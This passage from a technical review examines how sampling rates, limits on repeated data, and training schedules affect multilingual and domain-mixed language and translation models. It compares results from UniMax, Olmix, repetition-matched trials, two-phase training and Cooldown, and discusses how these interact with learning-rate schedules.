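| 13 billion | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

UniMax did best at every model size, but its lead over τ = 3.33 shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4 as the models grew. If the gain came from preventing overfitting, the largest model should have gained the most from a limit on repetition, because it overfitted Yoruba the most at τ = 3.33.

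The choice of languages probably explains it. TyDi QA includes none of the smallest languages in the corpus, and at 13 billion parameters more than half of the gain comes from Bengali, whose score rises from 86.6 to 89.5. Going by the sampling rates Chung and colleagues list, the run at τ = 3.33 used only about a sixth of the available Bengali text, so repetition cannot have harmed Bengali. UniMax simply gave it a larger share of training, 1.48% instead of 0.95%. These results are good evidence for sampling large and medium languages more evenly, but much weaker evidence for the limit on passes.

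Changing the limit on passes had little effect in a direct test. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, raising the limit from one pass to five lowered the average score by 0.7 points, and raising it from one to ten lowered the score by 0.4. Some of this is probably noise, since ten passes did better than five. In a run four times as long, UniMax's lead over τ = 3.33 was 0.3 points.

The even split lowered English scores surprisingly little. At 13 billion parameters, the English score was 79.1 with proportional sampling, which used 47.7% of training for English, and 78.1 with UniMax, which used about 1%. Chung and colleagues attribute the small drop to transfer from the other languages. The smallest model's score dropped more, by 2.2 points, as one would expect if its capacity was more limited.

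UniMax beat both temperature settings on a 2021 WMT translation task at all three model sizes. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it tied with τ = 3.33 in the two larger models.

Choi and colleagues tried UniMax on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic, and found it no better than τ = 3.33. They report neither the scores nor the value of N in their main text, so it is hard to tell how strong the test was. The choice of languages again matters, because only English and Hindi are large. That leaves UniMax little to even out, and it can reduce repetition of the other three only by cutting their rates. In a run of a trillion characters, for example, τ = 3.33 would make about 47 passes over the Gaelic text. A limit of four passes would lower Gaelic's rate from 3.8% to 0.3%, and Choi and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that a model learns less from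 each example at low rates.

N can also differ between tasks. Because the best number of passes varies with the model and the data, a developer could set a separate limit for each dataset, then sort the datasets by the maximum training each may receive instead of by size. UniMax offers no way to find these limits. A developer could find them with Sedova and colleagues' law for repeated data, whereas the double power law would need refitting for each training length.

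### Limits inside a search for the best mixture

UniMax treats every language as equally valuable once it has enough text. A developer mixing web pages, code and mathematics usually has a different goal, such as the best average score on a set of tests. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, search for the mixture that meets this goal and limit repetition during the search. If domain i has Nᵢ tokens and the full run has R, its share pᵢ must satisfy

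pᵢ ≤ kNᵢ / R

where k is the maximum number of passes. This is the same ceiling on the sampling rate as before, now applied to every domain at once. If code makes up 5% of the data and the run is as long as the whole collection, a 40% share for code would mean eight passes.

The search begins with a "swarm" of small models, each with 30 million parameters and its own random mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues test every model on 52 tasks and measure the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, where lower is better. For each task they fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture:

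loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_m p_m)

In this formula, m is the number of domains, c is the part of the loss that no mixture removes, and each a measures how much a domain helps or hurts. The recommendation is to train at least 3(m + 1) small models. The last step is to find the mixture that minimizes the average predicted loss plus a small penalty for departing from the natural proportions.

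The limit on passes can apply to the random mixtures in the swarm, to the final choice, or to both. Chen, Murray and colleagues tried all three options on web text divided into 24 topics, with k = 4 and a planned run of 6 trillion tokens. They then trained a billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture.

| Where the limit applies | Most passes over any topic | Average loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
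| Swarm only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Final choice only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Limiting only the final choice worked best. Limiting only the swarm did not enforce the rule, because the formula could still lead to a mixture outside the range of the small runs. Limiting both gave the worst loss, probably because the swarm then included too few mixtures to fit the formula well.

This experiment shows how to obey a limit with little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether four is the right limit. The billion-parameter models trained on only 100 billion tokens, a sixtieth of the planned run. If they drew from the full collection, they made less than a tenth of a pass over any topic, so repetition could not have affected them.

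The value of k strongly affects the chosen mixture. When Chen, Murray and colleagues raised the limit k from 2 to 5 and then removed it, the share of the most useful topics, such as software development, kept rising, while the share of literature fell steadily. At a low k, part of literature's share would have gone to software if there had been more software data.

### When a short trial picks the wrong mixture

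Developers often choose a mixture in short trials and then use it in a much longer run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues show why this fails when one dataset is small. They mixed 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, with web text that never repeated. At each training length they varied the WikiText share in steps of five percentage points and looked for the lowest held-out loss on WikiText. These are the results for their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters:

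| Tokens in the run | Best WikiText share | Passes over WikiText | Best share with repetition matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

Going by the shortest trial, one would train only on WikiText. That is sensible for a run that makes just two passes over the dataset, but the full run would make 32 passes.

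The last column shows their remedy, which is to shrink the data along with the run. Suppose the full run has T tokens and draws a share p of them from a dataset of D tokens, so that it makes pT/D passes. A trial with 1/S of the training and 1/S of the data makes

p(T/S) / (D/S) = pT/D

passes, exactly as many as the full run. If the trial keeps the whole dataset, it makes only 1/S as many. Zhou and colleagues credit the developers of MiniMax-01, a language model released in 2025, with first using this procedure, though not with isolating repetition as the reason it works.

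With 1/16 of the tokens, the matched trial for the 1.17-billion-parameter model missed the best web-text share by 0.10, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary trial. The table lists both errors for every model size, including those from a second set of experiments that used PubMed medical abstracts instead of WikiText.

| Parameters | WikiText, ordinary | WikiText, matched | PubMed, ordinary | PubMed, matched |
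|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Matching made the prediction worse for the smallest model. The matched trial recommended 20% WikiText, but in the full run that model did best with 75%, or about 24 passes. Zhou and colleagues think a sixteenth of WikiText, only 7.3 million tokens, is too little text for such a small model to learn from.

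The French–Romanian model might have the same problem. A matched trial at 1/16 scale would take 28,125 steps and use 38,145 Romanian pairs. At a rate of 40%, it would make 302 passes over the Romanian data, the same as the full run, but with so little data the best rate could easily be different.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.85 also depends on a weak comparison, which reuses the ordinary trial's share unchanged in the long run. If a developer kept the number of passes the same instead, two passes would mean a WikiText share of about 6%, and the error would be only 0.09. This supports Zhou and colleagues' diagnosis, since repetition is the quantity that carries over to the long run, but it makes subsampling look less essential.

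Adding a second ordinary trial, twice as long, had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used the pair to extrapolate the best number of passes to the full run, which cut the error for the largest model on WikiText from 0.85 to 0.09. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the error from two ordinary trials was lower than that from two matched ones by more than 0.05 in four cases, and higher by more than 0.05 in one. For the largest model on WikiText, the ordinary method's error was 0.05 with three trials and 0.01 with four, compared with 0.22 and 0.11 for the matched method. The main advantage of matching is therefore that it needs less compute. A single trial uses 6% of the tokens in the full run for each mixture tested, while two trials use 19% and four use 94%.

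One matched trial was not enough for mixtures of three sources. With WikiText, PubMed and web text, it took two trials to find the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model and four to come close for the 124-million-parameter model.

All these shares are best for the scarce text alone, because Zhou and colleagues did not count the loss on web text. Most of their results come from single runs, although repeating ten of the largest model's configurations with three random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.01.

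The same mismatch could affect *Olmix*. Its small models train on 3 billion tokens each, too few to repeat a large domain, so the fitted formula cannot capture the harm from repetition. The limit k has to account for that harm separately.

### How recent models set their rates

The Allen Institute for AI used the *Olmix* method for its open English-language models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times in a run of roughly 6 trillion tokens. The amounts in the final mixture show how they used that freedom:

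| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

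The smallest source gets less than one pass, so the developers did not repeat text just because it was scarce. They also varied repetition within the web pages by quality, discarding the worst text and repeating the best up to seven times, a maximum they chose by experiment. In a test that selected 250 billion tokens from a trillion, several copies of the top 5% plus single copies of other good text worked better than one copy of the top quarter.

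UniMax is still used for multilingual training. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes models that continued training with a budget of 850 billion characters and at most six passes over each language. They made one pass over Swedish and Persian, about 1.8 over Finnish, 4.5 over Estonian and six over every other language. The researchers based the six-pass limit on Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass rule.

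Other developers still set the balance by temperature, as in *Equity with Efficiency*, or by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate sampling factor for each language. The developers halved the English and code data and oversampled Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, the languages they cared about most.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages that prioritizes English and Russian. Temperature sampling and UniMax both improved performance in the low-resource languages but worsened it in English and Russian, so the developers kept proportional sampling across languages.

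They also found that equal amounts of text can differ greatly in value. In two-language trials, adding Russian to English steadily improved the model's Russian, while adding Chinese beyond a certain point barely improved its Chinese and did more damage to its English. They attribute this to the poor quality of the Chinese web text. A rule based only on dataset size and training length would give both languages the same share.

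## Changing the sampling rate during training

At a fixed sampling rate, training longer on French also repeats more of the Romanian data. If this repetition is why Romanian overfits, training on the two tasks at different times should help, but only when one task has much less data than the other. Choi and colleagues tested this with a schedule that leaves out the small task for most of the run.

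### French first, then both languages

Their method has three steps:

1. Train on French alone for 400,000 steps.
2. Reset the optimiser and start the learning rate schedule again.
3. Train on French and Romanian together for 50,000 steps at a fixed rate.

They call this "pre-training joint fine-tuning", although the model trains on ordinary translation throughout. They reset the learning rate because a model learns a new task extremely slowly once that rate has decayed. For the mixed phase, they tried the same nine sampling rates as in their fixed-rate sweep.

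The two-phase models went beyond the fixed-rate trade-off curve. Romanian improved significantly, in both held-out loss and BLEU, "without completely sacrificing" French. The best Romanian rate was 50% in the mixed phase, compared with 40% for a fixed rate. These are the amounts of training behind the best Romanian model from each method:

| | Fixed rate, 40% Romanian | French first, then 50% Romanian |
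|---|---|---|
| Romanian pairs drawn | 184 million | 26 million |
| Passes over Romanian | 302 | 42 |
| French pairs drawn | 276 million | 435 million |
| Passes over French | 6.8 | 10.7 |

The two-phase model translated into Romanian better after about a seventh as much training on it. The method also worked for Hindi, after 300,000 steps of French, and for networks with six encoder and six decoder layers. The Hindi result surprised Choi and colleagues because Hindi is less similar to French than Romanian is. One likely reason it worked is that both tasks translate from English, so the French phase already trains the model to read English sentences.

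The method did not improve the trade-off curve for French and Chinese, which both have ample data. Choi and colleagues trained on French for 300,000 steps and then on the mixture for another 300,000. The loss on each language depended on how much of that language the model had seen, and training on French first neither sped up nor slowed down the learning of Chinese.

The overfitting explanation predicts this, but a head start from French should also matter less when Chinese has 26 million pairs of its own. The schedule also limits Chinese more than a fixed rate does, since even a 90% share of the mixed phase gives Chinese only 45% of all the examples. The two-phase models compared slightly better on BLEU than on loss, matching the Chinese BLEU score of models trained jointly for all 600,000 steps.

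### Separating the causes

Less repetition cannot explain the whole Romanian gain. At a fixed rate of 10%, the model made about 75 passes over the Romanian data, far fewer than at 40%, yet it did worse on Romanian. The two-phase model made 42 passes and did better than both. A fixed rate of 5.6% would also give 42 passes, but the lowest rate in Choi and colleagues' sweep was 10%. A run at 5.6% would be the most direct test of whether the timing of the passes matters.

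Choi and colleagues point to two other causes. The mixed phase starts from a model whose Romanian loss is already lower than an untrained network's, and the model then learns more from each Romanian example because the sampling rate is high. One could measure the two effects separately by training a network from scratch on the mixture for 50,000 steps and comparing the results.

They also suggest that the French phase acts as a regulariser, because the two-phase models had a higher Romanian training loss but a lower held-out loss. But a model that makes 42 passes over the Romanian sentences instead of 302 should fit them less closely anyway, so the apparent regularisation may just be the effect of less repetition. Raising dropout in the fixed-rate models did not produce the same gain.

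Two more controls rule out simpler explanations. In the first, Choi and colleagues reset the optimiser and learning rate of fixed-rate models at the same point but left the sampling rate unchanged. These models did poorly, so the reset alone does not explain the gain. In the second, they trained on Romanian alone after the French phase. The model forgot much of its French, and its Romanian was also worse than with the mixture.

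The comparison slightly favours the two-phase method in one respect. Choi and colleagues tried up to four warm-up lengths (the number of steps over which the learning rate rises) for the mixed phase, but only one for the fixed-rate models.

### Five languages and 13 billion parameters

Choi and colleagues also tried the method on a 13-billion-parameter language model. They trained it first on English, then on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic at τ = 3.33. The comparison model used the same temperature from the start.

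The two-phase model did best on every language except Hindi. The gains were large for the three small languages and slight for English. Both models sampled the small languages at the same rates, so a higher rate cannot explain the gains. The remaining explanations are the head start from English and the smaller number of passes over the small languages' data. Resetting the learning rate halfway through the comparison run also helped, but less than the two-phase method.

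A further test varied the length of the English phase in a smaller model, with the total fixed at 500,000 steps. A longer English phase improved performance on the three languages with the least text, even though it left less time to train on them. Hindi got worse because it had enough text to benefit from the training time it lost. English also got worse, because restarting the learning rate temporarily raised its loss and a short mixed phase left little time to recover.

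For translation, they instead kept the mixed phase at 50,000 steps and lengthened the first phase, on French, which improved the whole trade-off curve. They therefore recommend a fairly short first phase when the total training budget is fixed, and otherwise the longest first phase that is practical.

### Cooldown does the reverse

The Cooldown schedule from *Upsample or Upweight?* samples small languages heavily at the start and reduces their share before the model overfits to them. The paper's translation model trained for 30,000 steps at τ = 5, then another 30,000 at τ = 1.

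The experiment covered translation from English into nine languages, with between 76,000 and 1 million sentence pairs each. The table gives average BLEU for the three languages with a million pairs and the four with fewer than 500,000. DoReMi, in the last row, trains small extra models to find good sampling rates.

| Method | Large languages | Small languages, as published | Small languages, recalculated |
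|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 33.3 |
| τ = 5 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 35.9 |
| τ = 100 | 26.2 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| UniMax | 26.7 | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| Large languages first | 26.7 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| Cooldown | 28.1 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| DoReMi | 26.7 | 32.4 | 35.1 |

According to the paper's text, Cooldown raised scores on the small languages by 3.1 BLEU over proportional sampling. The gain is 2.0 when calculated from the paper's published averages and 2.9 when calculated from the four individual scores. The paper also reports a gain of 0.7 for the two medium-sized languages, but their average was 23.0 with both methods.

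Compared with τ = 5, Cooldown mostly helped the large languages, which gained 1.5 points. The small languages gained 0.3 at most. Uyghur, the smallest language, shows signs of overfitting. It scored 10.8 at τ = 1, 9.4 at τ = 5 and 11.0 with Cooldown. But Kazakh, with only slightly more data, did best at high temperatures.

The table has no results for a fixed temperature between 1 and 5. Averaged over the run, Cooldown gives Uyghur about 4.9% of the training and each large language 17.6%. A fixed temperature of 2 would give almost the same shares, 4.7% and 17.0%. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the order of the sampling rates or only from a better overall balance.

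The second experiment trained a language model on four languages for 50,000 steps at τ = 5 and 50,000 at τ = 1. The table shows held-out loss, with the amount of available text in brackets.

| Method | English (2,733 billion tokens) | Italian (162 billion) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
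| τ = 100 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| UniMax | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| Large languages first | 2.77 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| DoReMi | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.89 |

Cooldown beat every other method that needs no extra models, except on English, where proportional sampling was better. Overfitting probably doesn't explain Cooldown's lead over τ = 5 on Italian and Chinese, because a run of this length would hardly repeat such large datasets.

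Some of the differences are also hard to explain by sampling. Italian gets about a quarter of the training at both τ = 5 and τ = 100, but its loss differs by 0.13. Cooldown's English loss is 2.75 in this comparison and 2.59 in a later table, although its other three losses are identical in both. Loss differences of 0.1 to 0.2 may therefore mean little.

That later table compares Cooldown with two schedules that lower the temperature in many small steps. Both did worse than Cooldown on all four languages, with English losses of 3.17 and 3.31, so changing the temperature once worked better than changing it gradually.

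### Why the two methods seem to conflict

The cleanest test of order in *Upsample or Upweight?* paired Chinese with Romanian. One model trained for 15,000 steps at τ = 5 and then 15,000 at τ = 1, and the other did the same in reverse. Both drew the same number of Romanian pairs. Romanian improved faster and ended up better when the high temperature came first, at little cost to Chinese. (One of the paper's headings states the opposite, but the text and the plotted results agree.)

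Choi and colleagues had a similar experience when they raised the small task's rate gradually within one run. Their usual cosine schedule had brought the learning rate close to zero by the time the small task had a large share, so the model learned little from that task. Lowering the learning rate more slowly, with the inverse square root of the step number, solved this problem but made the overall results worse. Their two-phase method avoids having to choose between the two schedules by restarting the learning rate.

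*Upsample or Upweight?* does not mention a restart in either its test of order or its version of Choi and colleagues' method. It used the inverse-square-root schedule, so the learning rate was at 52% of its peak after 15,000 steps and 37% after 30,000. This puts Romanian data seen late in training at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than under a cosine schedule.

Its version of the two-phase method also behaved oddly in the nine-language experiment, scoring within 0.2 BLEU of fixed sampling at τ = 5 on every language. Leaving the small languages out of an entire phase should have changed the scores more, so this was probably a weak test of the method. Choi and colleagues, whose paper came out a year earlier, also didn't test a schedule that starts with a high rate for the small task and then lowers it.

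The data imbalance is also smaller in the nine-language experiment, where the largest language has 13 times as much data as the smallest, compared with 67 times for French and Romanian. A long phase of training on the large languages alone is less useful when they have only a million pairs each.

A fair comparison would train French–Romanian models on the same number of Romanian pairs, placed early, late or evenly throughout the run. It would also tune the learning rate schedule separately for each order, since the best schedule is unlikely to be the same for all three.

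### How the learning rate changes the best order

Experiments with language models show that the order of training data can matter even when no text repeats. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from code-rich text. They trained ten models for each learning rate schedule, placing the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time.

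One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The code-rich text worked best when placed just before the cut. It worked less well at the very end, where developers often put their best data.

Bergsma and colleagues explain this through AdamW, which shrinks the existing parameters slightly at each step and then adds a new update. The weight of step i's update in the final model is

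cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay and T is the last step. The first factor, ηᵢλ, is small if the learning rate is low when the data arrive. The other factors measure how much later steps erode the update.

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, the learning rate times the weight decay (ηλ) starts at 0.0003, and the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its initial value after step 7,000. Compared with a full-sized update that hasn't decayed, an update from the first step has a final weight of 12%, one from just before the cut has 99%, and one from the last step has 1%. Bergsma and colleagues also reduce the predicted influence of early data, because the model changes so much afterwards that old updates become less useful.

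This account may partly explain Cooldown's success. Its translation models used no weight decay, so the weight of an update depended only on the learning rate, which was highest early in the run. Later changes to the model have the opposite effect, so the formula alone is not enough to predict which order should work better.

Other experiments also show that the learning rate can decide the result. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text sorted from worst to best. With a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat a random one, but the advantage shrank as they made the learning rate decay for longer or further. They preserved some of the benefit by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak, or by averaging the last few saved models, which reduces noise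 much as decay does. Combining both methods with the sorted order raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with ordinary decay.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test in which developers increased the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell. With a cosine schedule, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score.

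*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the best time to introduce a task's data can depend on the learning rate schedule. The researchers trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved all the mathematics for the end or mixed it with web text earlier in the continued run. Mixing it in earlier gave a lower mathematics loss when the learning rate fell throughout the continued run, but saving it for the end was better when the learning rate stayed constant.

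The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics data was added and lowering it only towards the end. In the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay covered the last 40% of the mathematics period if the share of mathematics data was constant, and the last 20% if the share rose gradually. A delayed decay worked best in all 19 sweeps, including those on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

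The model was trained on the mathematics text at most once, so overfitting from repetition cannot explain the result. If one training order works better than another, that is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the experiment also controls for the learning rate. Choi and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they restarted the learning rate for French–Chinese as well and found no improvement in loss there.

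### Restarting the learning rate or decaying it once

Restarting the learning rate after it has reached zero may not be the best way to introduce a small dataset. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with a target dataset of 4 million tokens. The target data was code, mathematics or instruction-following examples, and the rest was general web text.

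They compared methods by data efficiency, which is how many times as much target data one method would need to match another's loss. One method trained on the general text, reset the optimiser and then trained on the target data with a new learning rate schedule. The other used a single schedule that kept the learning rate high for most of the run and lowered it only in the last 10%. The single schedule was 9.92 times as data-efficient for code, 6.37 times for mathematics and 2.77 times for instructions.

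*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides similar evidence. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, a constant learning rate during the first stage consistently gave better results after fine-tuning than a decaying one.

For French and Romanian, this suggests training on French at a high learning rate, adding Romanian while the learning rate is still high, and then lowering it once. Choi and colleagues' method might work even better that way, but in all their translation runs they lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of the French phase.

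### Forgetting the large task

When training moves to new data, a model can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier kind of data into the later phase. Choi and colleagues do this in their mixed phase by continuing to train on French.

Replay can help the small task too. Kotha and Liang found that mixing general text into the final stage lowered the loss on the target data, although it made the training data less like the target. They then allowed some of the target data to appear earlier in the run. The table shows data efficiency relative to saving all the target data for the end and training on it alone. Every run uses a single learning rate schedule.

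| Schedule | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data alone at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target data mixed with general text at the end | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Best division between early and late | 1.53 | 2.49 | 4.80 |

The second row matches Choi and colleagues' finding that Romanian did worse when the final phase contained only Romanian data. Kotha and Liang suggest that this happens because the sudden change of data makes the first steps unstable, and because a model training only on a tiny dataset tends to fit its noise.

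The results in the last row support a compromise on timing. Seeing some of the target data early helped the model with mathematics and instructions, but not with code. Replay helped less as more of the target data appeared in the first stage, and it no longer helped when that stage included three-quarters of the data.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on an existing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 200 million tokens of Basque. Mixing in general text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. But if half the final phase is general text, training takes twice as many steps to get through the same amount of Basque.

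### Early or late depends on the size of the dataset

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* makes the strongest recent case for introducing scarce data early. It compares two groups of billion-parameter models. One group trained on 200 billion tokens that included a specialised dataset throughout, while the other trained only on general text. Both groups then trained on the specialised data alone, stopping when held-out loss was lowest.

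With 300 million specialised tokens, early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. It also reduced forgetting of general text, because the models needed less adjustment in the final stage. Adding 10% or 20% of general text to the final stage helped models without early exposure, but not enough to close the gap on music.

Every model ended with a stage on the specialised data, so this is evidence for training on that data both early and late. It does not show that early exposure could replace the final stage.

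The advantage also depended on dataset size. When the researchers cut the music to 30 million or 3 million tokens, mixing it in from the start became less useful in long runs and sometimes harmful. They then tried adding music at a rate of 1% for only the last 20 billion tokens before the final stage. The table shows the number of passes over the music before that stage under each choice.

| Music tokens | 0.1% of the whole run | 1% of the whole run | 1% of the last 20 billion tokens |
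|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 30 million | 6.7 | 67 | 6.7 |
| 3 million | 67 | 667 | 67 |

When the data-poor task had 30 million tokens of data, introducing it late in training worked better than mixing it in from the start. Fewer repetitions cannot be the whole reason, because sampling the task at 0.1% throughout training makes exactly as many passes over its data as introducing it late. The model gained more when the same number of passes came late and at a higher rate. When the task had only 3 million tokens, the model overfitted badly even with late introduction.

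The Romanian dataset, with roughly 18 million tokens, is closer in size to the 30-million-token music set than to the 300-million-token one. If the pattern carries over to translation, Romanian should do better when its data comes late in training, as Choi and colleagues found. The dataset size above which early exposure helps probably differs between tasks, and these experiments measured it only for music.
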